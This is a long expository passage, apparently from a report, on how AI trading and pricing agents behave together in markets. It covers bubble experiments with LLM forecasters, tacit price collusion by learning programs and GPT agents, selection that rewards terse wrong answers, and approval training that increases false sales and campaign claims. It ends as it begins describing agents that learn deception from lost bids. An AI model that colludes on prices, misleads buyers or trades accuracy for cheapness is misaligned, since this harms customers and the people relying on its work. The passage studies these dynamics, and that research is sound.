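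The study's estimate for stock markets worldwide is about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. This is its least certain figure, since it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange to markets with different rules and traders. But it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races take place. The estimate measures the money at stake in the races. The waste is what firms spend trying to win that money, including on undersea cables, microwave links, satellites and space on the rooftops of exchanges.

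In the London data, a small group of firms did get ahead. Three firms won about 55% of the races and were among the losers in about 66%, while the top six won 82% and were among the losers in 87%. These firms were mostly racing one another, much like the ten firms with the cable, but as a group they profited at other traders' expense. Of the offers taken in races, the top six took about 80% but had posted only 42%. These regular winners therefore have good reason to oppose changes to the rules, even if each of them would like to spend less on cables.

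No firm could end the speed race by leaving it, because the other firms would divide the prize. This makes the speed race a clearer example of an agent-agnostic process than the flash crash, which needed an unusually large order to set it off.

### What algorithms have improved

In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Aquilina and colleagues, who criticize the race for speed, write that the move to electronic markets has on the whole clearly and measurably reduced the cost of trading, and they cite work by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, among others. One reason is that a firm can run nearly the same software in dozens of markets, which makes it far cheaper to stand ready to buy and sell in each. In the days before the flash crash, high-frequency traders supplied about a third of the standing offers that others accepted in the E-mini. An investor could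 usually buy at once at a price a quarter of a point above what a seller would get.

Faster arbitrage also improves prices. Someone buying SPY was less likely in 2011 than in 2005 to pay a price that no longer reflected the futures market. The benefit to investors is less clear when a price gap lasts 6 milliseconds instead of 7. Households saving for retirement can safely ignore a charge of half a basis point, as Aquilina and colleagues point out, but for a large pension fund it adds up.

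The timing of the gains suggests that most did not require the later stages of the race. Trading costs fell mainly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. In about 2010, traders still measured the race in thousandths of a second. They now measure it in millionths and billionths. If the benefits came mostly from automation, exchanges could stop rewarding traders for being a few microseconds faster and still keep nearly all of the benefits. Budish and colleagues propose to do this by processing orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second.

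## Do AI traders move together more than people do?

The algorithms in the flash crash followed rules that programmers had written. An AI agent built on an LLM can also read news, estimate what a share is worth and change its approach when it does badly. Researchers still rely mostly on laboratory experiments to study whether a market full of such agents would be steadier than one full of people, because few firms let AI agents trade on their own.

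### How far AI agents trade today

The best evidence for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered the detailed questions about agents. These 105 firms reported the following uses:

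| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades. Large trading firms are cautious too. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

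The firms reported these figures themselves, and the sample is small. The figures also provide little evidence of how independent the firms' decisions are. If agents at many firms recommend the same sale and the staff usually agree, the firms will sell together even though a person approved every trade.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, took up the subject in November 2026. It wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considers agents to be of limited use in the most important financial functions. It is concerned that agents at different institutions could respond to similar information and move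 money faster than banks or regulators can react, even if every agent works as intended.

### A forecast that nearly confirms itself

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put LLMs into an experiment that the economist Cars Hommes, one of the co-authors, had helped to run with people in 2008. Each participant plays an adviser to a pension fund and predicts the price of a share. There are six participants and 50 periods, and the participants cannot communicate. In each period they forecast the next period's price, and their average forecast determines the current price:

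price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects the 5% interest that cash would earn instead. The share's fundamental value, meaning what its future dividends are worth today, is 3 / 0.05 = 60. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate, so they could calculate this value. They do not see the price formula, but they know that higher forecasts lead pension funds to buy more.

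Suppose all six forecast 63. The price is then 66 / 1.05, or about 62.9. If they forecast 63 again in the next period, the price is again about 62.9, so their first forecast was wrong by only 0.14. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and this one earns more than 1,299. The participants can't tell from their results that the share is overpriced.

A participant who values the share correctly earns slightly less than the others when they all overvalue it. If five participants forecast 63 and one forecasts the correct value of 60 in both periods, the price is about 62.4. The five earn about 1,290 points each, and the one who forecast 60 earns about 1,150. If the price were above 67, that participant would earn nothing, because a forecast that misses by more than 7 earns no points.

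The formula pulls the price back toward 60 only weakly, removing about a twenty-first of the gap between the average forecast and 60. Forecasters who expect a rise to continue easily outweigh this pull. Suppose the price has just gone from 60 to 66. Participants don't yet know the current price, so they have to forecast two steps ahead, and a straight line through the last two prices gives 78. If all six forecast 78, the price is 77. If they keep extrapolating this way, the next two prices are 98 and 135. The increases keep growing even though each participant assumes only that the last increase will repeat.

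### Which models formed bubbles

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, first in markets where all six participants ran on the same model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. Bubbles formed in the markets for five of the models: o3 and o3-mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and OLMO-Think from the research institute Ai2.

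| Participants | Runs with a bubble | Periods from start to peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| People (2008) | 5 of 6 | 15.6 | 3.2 |

The other ten models never formed a bubble. Three of them, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. The remaining seven, including GPT-4.1 and several small models, stayed roughly around 60 but made systematic errors.

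People formed bubbles more often than most of the models did, but the bubbles formed by o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B grew about twice as fast as the human ones and took longer to deflate. The averages for people are rough because they come from only six markets.

A model's ability seems to matter, but more capable models are not always steadier. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model must be capable enough to extrapolate a curve, and willing to make bold forecasts, before it can inflate a bubble, while a still more capable model works out that the answer is 60. One test supports the first half of this explanation. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles when it could reason before answering, but not after the researchers switched its reasoning off.

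The second half is less certain, because the 2008 experiment is public and may be in the models' training data. When the researchers asked each model about the experiment, all three models that stayed near 60 showed some sign of recognizing it or its main result. Recognition cannot fully explain why they stayed near 60, since o3 and GPT-4.1 also recognized the experiment, and o3 formed a bubble every time. But a model that has seen the problem before may trade more sensibly in this experiment than it would in a market where no simple calculation, such as dividing 3 by 0.05, gives the value of a share.

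### How steady models joined the bubble

Real markets would contain different models, so Saxena and colleagues also tested a market of six different models. Two had always formed bubbles on their own, two had made small errors without forming bubbles, and two, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, had stayed at or near 60. A bubble formed in 26 of 50 runs, which differed only in the randomness of the models' answers. In six of those 26, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and the bubble came later, so an overseer judging the market by its first half would have been wrong.

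The two steady models must have changed their behavior. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen much above 650, even with the other four forecasting the maximum of 1,000. In some runs the price rose well above that.

To see how this happened, the researchers placed a single GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini made the switch gradually, at first blending the trend with the fundamental value. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict the other participants' forecasts. It averaged 536 points a period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents around it. GPT-5 Mini averaged 320 in the same position.

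The two agents also had opposite effects on the market. Gemini-3-Flash, which was better at its job, made the swings sharper. With it in the sixth place, the average bubble peaked after 6.1 periods and lost half its height in 5.9. With GPT-5 Mini, the average bubble took 9.2 periods to peak and about as long to fall by half.

A bubble formed in every run, whichever model was the sixth participant, and the arithmetic suggests that no single participant could have prevented it. If five participants forecast 1,000 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is still about 806, and the sixth earns nothing. The experiment therefore contains a small agent-agnostic process. Participants are paid for predicting one another, so it makes sense for each of them to abandon the correct valuation. An inspector who tested Gemini-3-Flash in a market of its own copies would have found its forecasts perfectly stable.

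凤凰网 also describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to one another's moves.

### Following one's own information

The LLMs look much more independent in an experiment that rewards independence. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave LLMs a classic test of herding, which means doing what others do despite or regardless of one's own information. The models followed their own private signal in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the model and the setting. Human professionals had followed theirs in 46% to 51%. The remaining human decisions were not all herding, because traders could also stay out or bet against the crowd.

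In tests of this kind, traders act one after another, and the price adjusts after every trade. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50. The first trader gets a good hint and buys, which raises the price to 70. If the second trader gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel out and the share is worth 50 on average, so the second trader should sell at 70. If the second hint is also good, the share is worth about 84 on average, so the second trader should buy. Because the price already reflects the first trader's hint, the second trader gains nothing by copying the first.

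Hansen and Lee's traders gain by being right about the share, whatever the others believe, but in the forecasting market of *Machine Spirits*, being right about the share doesn't help unless the others agree. The same model could plausibly ignore the crowd in the first market and follow it in the second, much as Gode and Sunder's random traders did well or badly depending on the rules. Hansen and Lee also found that LLMs could be induced to herd when herding was profitable and they were explicitly told to maximize profit.

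### Moving together without copying

Traders can also act alike without paying attention to one another. In the herding test, each trader has a separate hint, but traders who use the same model to read the same news effectively share one.

Suppose 100 traders must each decide whether an ambiguous announcement is good or bad. Each follows its own reading, so none is herding. If the readings are independent and equally likely to go either way, about 50 traders will sell, and the chance that 70 or more will sell is roughly 1 in 25,000. If all 100 rely on one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is an even chance that they will all sell at once.

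Partial overlap is enough to matter. For *n* traders who each buy or sell one share, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the typical size of the gap between purchases and sales is

√( n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) )

With 100 independent traders, this imbalance comes to 10 shares. With a correlation of only 0.1, which would be hard to notice in any two traders, it is 33 shares, and with a correlation of 1 it is 100. Adding more independent traders shrinks the imbalance relative to the size of the market, but if the traders share even a small part of their reasoning, it stops shrinking.

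Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this possibility in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he described traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data. The distinction also matters for how regulators test. The Bank of England said its tests of AI in trading would focus on "herding", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A test that looked only for agents copying one another would not flag the 100 traders in the example.

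It is unclear how much British firms already share. In the survey by the Bank and the FCA, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. Three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. These figures are good reason to worry about a breakdown that hits many firms at once, but weaker evidence that the firms' systems make similar judgments, since two banks can rent computers from the same company and run different models on them. The firms themselves may not know how much they share. Only 24% said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

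People also crowd into the same trades without AI. The Bank of England notes that hedge funds in many government bond markets pursue similar strategies with a lot of borrowed money. When some of them cut their borrowing in 2026, their sales seem to have contributed to a rise in the interest rate on French government debt. It would be fairer to compare AI agents with these funds than with a hypothetical market in which everyone decides independently.

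Using a variety of models is not a simple remedy either. The calmest market in *Machine Spirits* had six copies of Gemini-3-Flash, which all forecast 60 every time. When models were mixed, calm was no longer certain. But markets with six copies of Qwen3-14B were just as consistently unstable, so a regulator would have to know in advance whether a market of identical models would be calm or unstable.

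### From forecasts to trades

The participants in *Machine Spirits* only made forecasts, but the LLM agents in *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) bought and sold shares. Each agent began with 100 units of cash, which earned 5% interest per period, and four shares, which paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0. The average dividend was 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, and the experimenters bought back all shares at a fixed price after 20 periods. Orders went into an auction, which set the price at which the most shares could change hands. The researchers tested 14 models. Each market had either 20 agents running on one model or 24 agents divided between two.

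The agents shared some habits with human traders. They tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost value, and their forecasts relied heavily on recent price changes. They wrote down their plans before each round, and during bubbles these plans included chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Ouyang and Sui suggest that the models picked up such habits from the human writing in their training data. If so, models from rival companies may share them.

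Earlier studies found that human investors' stated expectations have surprisingly little influence on what they buy and sell, perhaps because of inertia, trading costs or inattention. The AI agents traded much more closely in line with their forecasts. Human inertia may therefore help keep investors from all trading at once, though nobody designed it to. If a thousand people expect a fall, they will sell at different times and some will forget to sell, whereas a thousand agents with the same expectation may sell in the same minute.

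Instructions also affected bubbles, which became significantly smaller when the researchers told agents to avoid particular biases and grew when they encouraged the same biases. Ouyang and Sui see this as an opportunity for regulators, who could require stabilizing instructions. The finding also implies that a widely copied set of instructions could push many agents in the same direction, even if they run on different models.

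### What simulated markets leave out

In some respects, bubbles form more easily in these experiments than in real markets. In *Machine Spirits*, six forecasts determine the whole price, and no outsider can profit by betting that it will fall. Ouyang and Sui banned short selling, the usual way to make that bet, in which traders borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. An agent that thought the price was too high could sell its own shares, but then had no further influence. Real arbitrageurs can also sell short, at least while their investors let them.

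In other respects the experiments may understate the danger. Ouyang and Sui's agents could not borrow to buy shares, so no lender could force them to sell as prices fell. In each of the 50 periods in *Machine Spirits*, every agent answers before the next price appears, so the experiment could not produce anything like the flash crash, in which some traders withdrew while others were still selling.

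The population is also artificial, because all six forecasters stay in the market however badly they perform. In a real market, some firms would replace an agent that kept losing money. If they replaced it with whichever agent had earned the most, selection might favor agents like Gemini-3-Flash that profit from trends, but it might equally remove the trend-followers those agents profit from. The mixed market that ended in a bubble about half the time was also only one of thousands of possible combinations of the 15 models, and developers have since released stronger models than any of them.

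The largest gap is that none of the three experiments tests what happens when many agents read the same ambiguous announcement at the same moment, which is the situation that most worries Barr and the Financial Policy Committee. Participants in both of these markets see little besides prices, dividends and their own records, and Hansen and Lee's traders receive separate signals by design. The Bank of England is collaborating on Project Logos, which is working on simulated markets with AI portfolio managers. Nobody can compare the results with what such agents do in practice until they manage a noticeable share of real money.

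## Do pricing algorithms raise prices without an agreement?

In the forecasting market of *Machine Spirits*, AI agents earned more by predicting one another than by valuing the share correctly. Sellers can also profit by predicting one another, at their customers' expense. If each expects its rivals to match any price cut, none has much reason to cut, and prices can stay high without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion.

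Suppose two sellers each pay 1 per unit to make a product and compete for 100 customers, some of whom will buy nothing if prices are too high. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge 1.47 and earn 22 per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92 and earn 34 from each. But if both sellers charged 1.92, either could cut its price to 1.66 and earn 41 in that period, while the other's profit dropped to 20. Sellers who competed for only one period would therefore end up charging 1.47. If they compete every period, a cut earns an extra 7 once, but it may start a price war that reduces each seller's profit from 34 to 22 in every later period.

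### Programs that learned to punish

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two programs loose in this market to find prices by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of scores. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 scores, one for each price in each situation. A score, Q, estimates the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

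new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now.

Suppose α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and both sellers charged 1.92 last period. Staying at that price forever earns 34 per period, which is worth 34 / 0.05 = 680, and the score for cutting to 1.66 is also 680. One program tries the cut and earns 41. But its rival tends to respond with a lower price, so the best score in the new situation is only 640. The score for the cut falls to 0.85 × 680 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 640), or about 675, which is below the score for staying at 1.92 even though the cut earned more this period.

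The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually experiment less. Nobody instructed them to collude, and they could not communicate. Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the possible extra profit they captured:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The result is 0% if both sellers earn 22 and 100% if both earn 34. It was 85% in the main case and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Early experiments with people rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four, though some later ones did.

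High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have learned badly. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, programs held back output even more when they had no memory and so could not have punished a rival. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until their programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let it choose freely again. Where both had been charging 1.78, the other program then cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price did not gain from it.

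The programs therefore punished price cuts only temporarily. Programs that punished forever would have been stuck in a price war after the first random cut. In 92% of sessions, the programs returned to the high prices from every possible pair of starting prices, so in Flint's terms the high prices lie at the bottom of a very wide basin. The programs priced much more competitively when punishment could not work. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, the share of extra profit fell to 16%.

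### Slow learning and design choices

In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes. Profits start to rise well before then. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but what a program learns with one partner transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the share of extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20%. The programs then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

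The result also depends on how the program learns. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews this dispute. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices can end up competitive if a program also works out, after each period, what its other prices would have earned. The Q-learning programs update only their estimate for the price they charged, so they may overlook a profitable price cut for a long time. Other critics blame the high prices on too little experimentation. Calvano and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of that criticism, since extra profit tended to be highest when the programs experimented for longer. But the result does depend on the program's design, and little is known about which designs firms use.

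### German gas stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where gas stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time since 2013. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened after AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for stations whose behavior changed abruptly.

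Two of the four researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same title. The team tracked how often each station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. It classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest break within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in summer 2017.

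Well-run stations might be more likely to buy the software and might also have higher margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) even without it. To account for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters may subsidize new technology regardless of conditions at any one station. On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

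In local markets with two or three stations, however, margins rose only if every station adopted a pricing algorithm. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40%, while MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gave 30% in its announcement of a talk by Ershov. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins in two-station markets rose 38%, or 3.2 cents a liter, when both stations adopted one, and found no change when only one station did.

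This pattern matters because software can raise margins without weakening competition, for example by forecasting demand better. A station should get that benefit even if it has no rivals, or if its only rival still sets prices by hand, but neither kind of station measurably gained. The draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests a period of learning. It found that stations in these markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

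The main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behavior. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had direct information on which Swedish stations used which algorithms from 2021 to 2023. Margins were somewhat lower on average with AI, although AI stations charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. But only a handful of stations used AI, so most of them presumably had no AI rival nearby, and in Germany a lone adopter gained nothing either.

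### A few words in the prompt

LLMs largely avoid slow learning because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same two-seller market for 300 periods. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of coordination or retaliation. Prices consistently ended up above the competitive level.

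How far prices rose above the competitive level depended on a few lines of the prompt. One version told the agent to explore strategies but added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other invited risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The first version brought profits close to the monopoly level. The second produced an average price of 1.69 and about 55% of the possible extra profit. The note about lower prices gave the agents no new information, since agents with either prompt always answered yes when asked whether undercutting sells more. A shopkeeper could write either version without considering its effect on competition.

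Fish and colleagues also told the agents to prefer early profit to later profit, which should make retaliation less of a deterrent. Prices barely changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

The researchers tested whether such notes affected prices by rewinding their runs and replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount.

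In practice, the agents retaliated mildly. With the first prompt, an agent typically lowered its price by about a tenth of its rival's cut. In the example at the start of this section, a response that weak would cost the undercutter roughly 3 in later profits, less than its immediate gain of 7. The one-tenth figure is an average over ordinary play and may understate the response to a large cut. Still, the agents' reluctance to start a price war seems to have done more to keep prices high than any punishment they carried out.

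Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first prompt. After two years of progress in language models, the agents still priced above the competitive level. Their average price was 1.79, and they captured about 43% of the possible extra profit.

### Rivals with different programs

Sellers in a real market may buy from different vendors, and coordination might be harder between programs that do not share a decision rule. Lee tested this in a market with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79% of the possible extra profit with Claude, 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and none with GPT. The GPT result was not due to hard competition, since the agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left.

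Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than expected from their members' single-model markets, while markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market from settling.

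Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and won more customers. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. As with the GPT-4 agents, prices stayed high even though undercutting was rarely punished.

Prices can even rise without punishment. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that this can happen simply because one seller has faster software than the other. Suppose that in the two-seller market, one seller sets its price once a week while the other reacts within minutes, always choosing the price that earns it the most at that moment. The slow seller knows that any cut will bring a quick response and win few customers, so its best price is about 1.64. The fast seller's best response is about 1.55. The slow seller then earns 24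 and the fast seller 30, instead of 22 each. Neither seller threatens the other or gives up profit to punish it, so an investigator looking for punishment would find none.

### The market or the vendor

Some of the pressure toward higher prices comes from market conditions. It requires few sellers, prices that rivals can see, and quick reactions. Germany's price database helps drivers find cheap fuel, but it also gives every station's software live data on rivals' prices. Under such conditions, many different programs could learn that undercutting is unprofitable, so withdrawing one product might change little.

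Lee's results show the limits of that view, because sellers in the same market captured anything from none to 79% of the extra profit depending on the model they used. The agents were much less replaceable than the walkers in Critch's restaurant example. A vendor that chooses the model and writes the prompt may therefore also be choosing the price level, perhaps without knowing it.

The vendor's role is clearest when one system guides several rivals. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave competing agents a shared prompt. After each round of simulated markets, another LLM read the complete records and rewrote the prompt to give better general advice. The rules barred it from dictating specific prices or using the prompt to pass secrets between sellers. Even so, the agents used the advice to coordinate their prices, as Pilgrim, Krupenye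 and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. The operator of the shared optimizer could end this coordination alone by no longer advising rivals, so it is not strictly an emergent pressure. Plaintiffs have accused the American rental software company RealPage of playing a similar coordinating role.

Competition among programs might also reduce collusion. DeepSeek earned the most in Lee's mixed markets, but a market with only DeepSeek sellers captured just 24% of the extra profit. If sellers copied whichever model was earning the most, they could end up with lower prices that none of them wanted. However, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) provides evidence that collusion can persist. It treats the choice of pricing strategy as a game. In a set of six strategies, two kept profits close to the monopoly level and were stable, meaning that an owner whose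 rival used the same strategy could not gain by switching to any of the other five.

Nobody has established which explanation applies to the German stations. According to Harrington (2024), many of them adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, but the public data do not show whether neighboring stations used the same product. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software. If margins rose just as much where neighbors used different products, authorities would have reason to change market conditions. If margins rose only where neighbors shared a product, authorities would have reason to examine that product first.

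## Does competition change how AI systems behave?

In the pricing experiments, every seller stayed in the market no matter how little it earned. Careless agents displaced careful ones in the earlier example of Price's equation, but that was only arithmetic. In October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues published an experiment in which selection acted on real LLM agents.

### A market for arithmetic

Twenty agents answer arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each task. The prompts start as variations on two plain sentences telling the agent that it works for an arithmetic service and should submit a number.

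Each agent begins with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, the agent pays a fine of 500 for each wrong answer and nothing for the text it writes. In the token market, it pays nothing for wrong answers but 1 unit for every token it writes (a token is a word or part of a word). When an agent's balance falls below zero, the experimenters remove it. Its replacement gets a rewritten version of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude also does the rewriting, with instructions to vary the prompt but no hint about how to improve it.

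Both markets were harsh. At first the agents got 37% of answers right and wrote about 310 tokens per problem, so an average agent lost more than 200 units a round in either market and would go bankrupt in the fifth round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times for 25 rounds, along with a neutral condition that had no payments at all:

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
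|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The fall to 10% is the more important result, because nothing in the rules rewarded wrong answers. LLMs calculate better when they write out the steps, which uses tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, and it was almost as high in the neutral condition. The token market bankrupted the agents that wrote a lot, so it also removed the ones that worked carefully. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. Selection on one changes the other, even if the other has no effect on survival.

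By late in the token market, agents' prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from the same one of the original 20.

A model that rewrites prompts may tend to add advice about working carefully, whatever the market rewards. To measure this drift, the experimenters used a neutral condition in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose by 29 points, although with only ten runs this could be chance. As much as half of the 57-point improvement in the accuracy market may therefore have come from the rewriting. The decline in the token market is stronger evidence of selection, because the drift was in the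 opposite direction.

The agents could not have been scheming (secretly working toward aims of their own). They had no information about the charges or the possibility of bankruptcy, got no feedback on whether their answers were right, and kept no memory from one round to the next. The model that rewrote the prompts had no more information than they did.

Customers would stop paying for a calculator they knew was wrong nine times out of ten, but they don't check every answer. The averages in the table allow a rough estimate of how much checking it would take to favor a careful agent over a terse one. Suppose a market charges agents 1 per token and fines them 500 for each error that a customer catches. A careful agent writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time, and a terse one writes 160 and is wrong 90% of the time. If customers check every answer, the careful agent's average cost is 473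 and the terse agent's is 610. If they check half, the costs are 458 and 385. The careful agent has the lower cost only when customers check more than about two thirds of the answers.

Pilgrim and colleagues did not test such a mixed market. They expect some pressure toward brevity in practice, because tokens cost money or are limited in most real AI systems. They think quality is more likely to fall where nobody can verify the work or nobody bothers to.

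### Training a model to win approval

A developer can train a model directly on what customers, voters or readers prefer. This changes how one model behaves, whereas selection among agents changes which agents survive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, based on a description from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model only on the more popular pitch. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the procedure with campaign statements for political candidates and with social media posts about news articles. Another model compared each message with its source and flagged false or misleading claims, and human checkers mostly agreed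 with its flags.

The table gives the results for the second version. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model beat the untrained one in 55.9% of contests.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
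| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The campaign statements also used more populist language, which El and Zou count as a harm, though that is more debatable.

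Two rows of the table do not fit El and Zou's description of a bargain in which a model wins more by behaving worse. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, and Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but sold barely better. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, reflects a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The summary also lists a 4.9% gain in votes beside a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the model with that increase gained only 2.4 points in votes. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average, but election disinformation did not.

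The gain in sales carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But the simulated customers who provided the training signal saw only the two pitches and could not look up the watch case or return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims, which might reduce the problem.

A company can train an AI system for approval even if it has no rivals, and it can penalize false claims during the same training. To that extent, the company can be held responsible. Competition matters when a company would rather not train for approval but loses customers to others that do.

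### Learning from a lost contract

Agents can also adapt by revising their own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but cannot charge less than $6,500. Neither can honestly promise what the client wants, and the client sees only what the bidders say. After a session, an agent considers why it won or lost and rewrites its instructions once.

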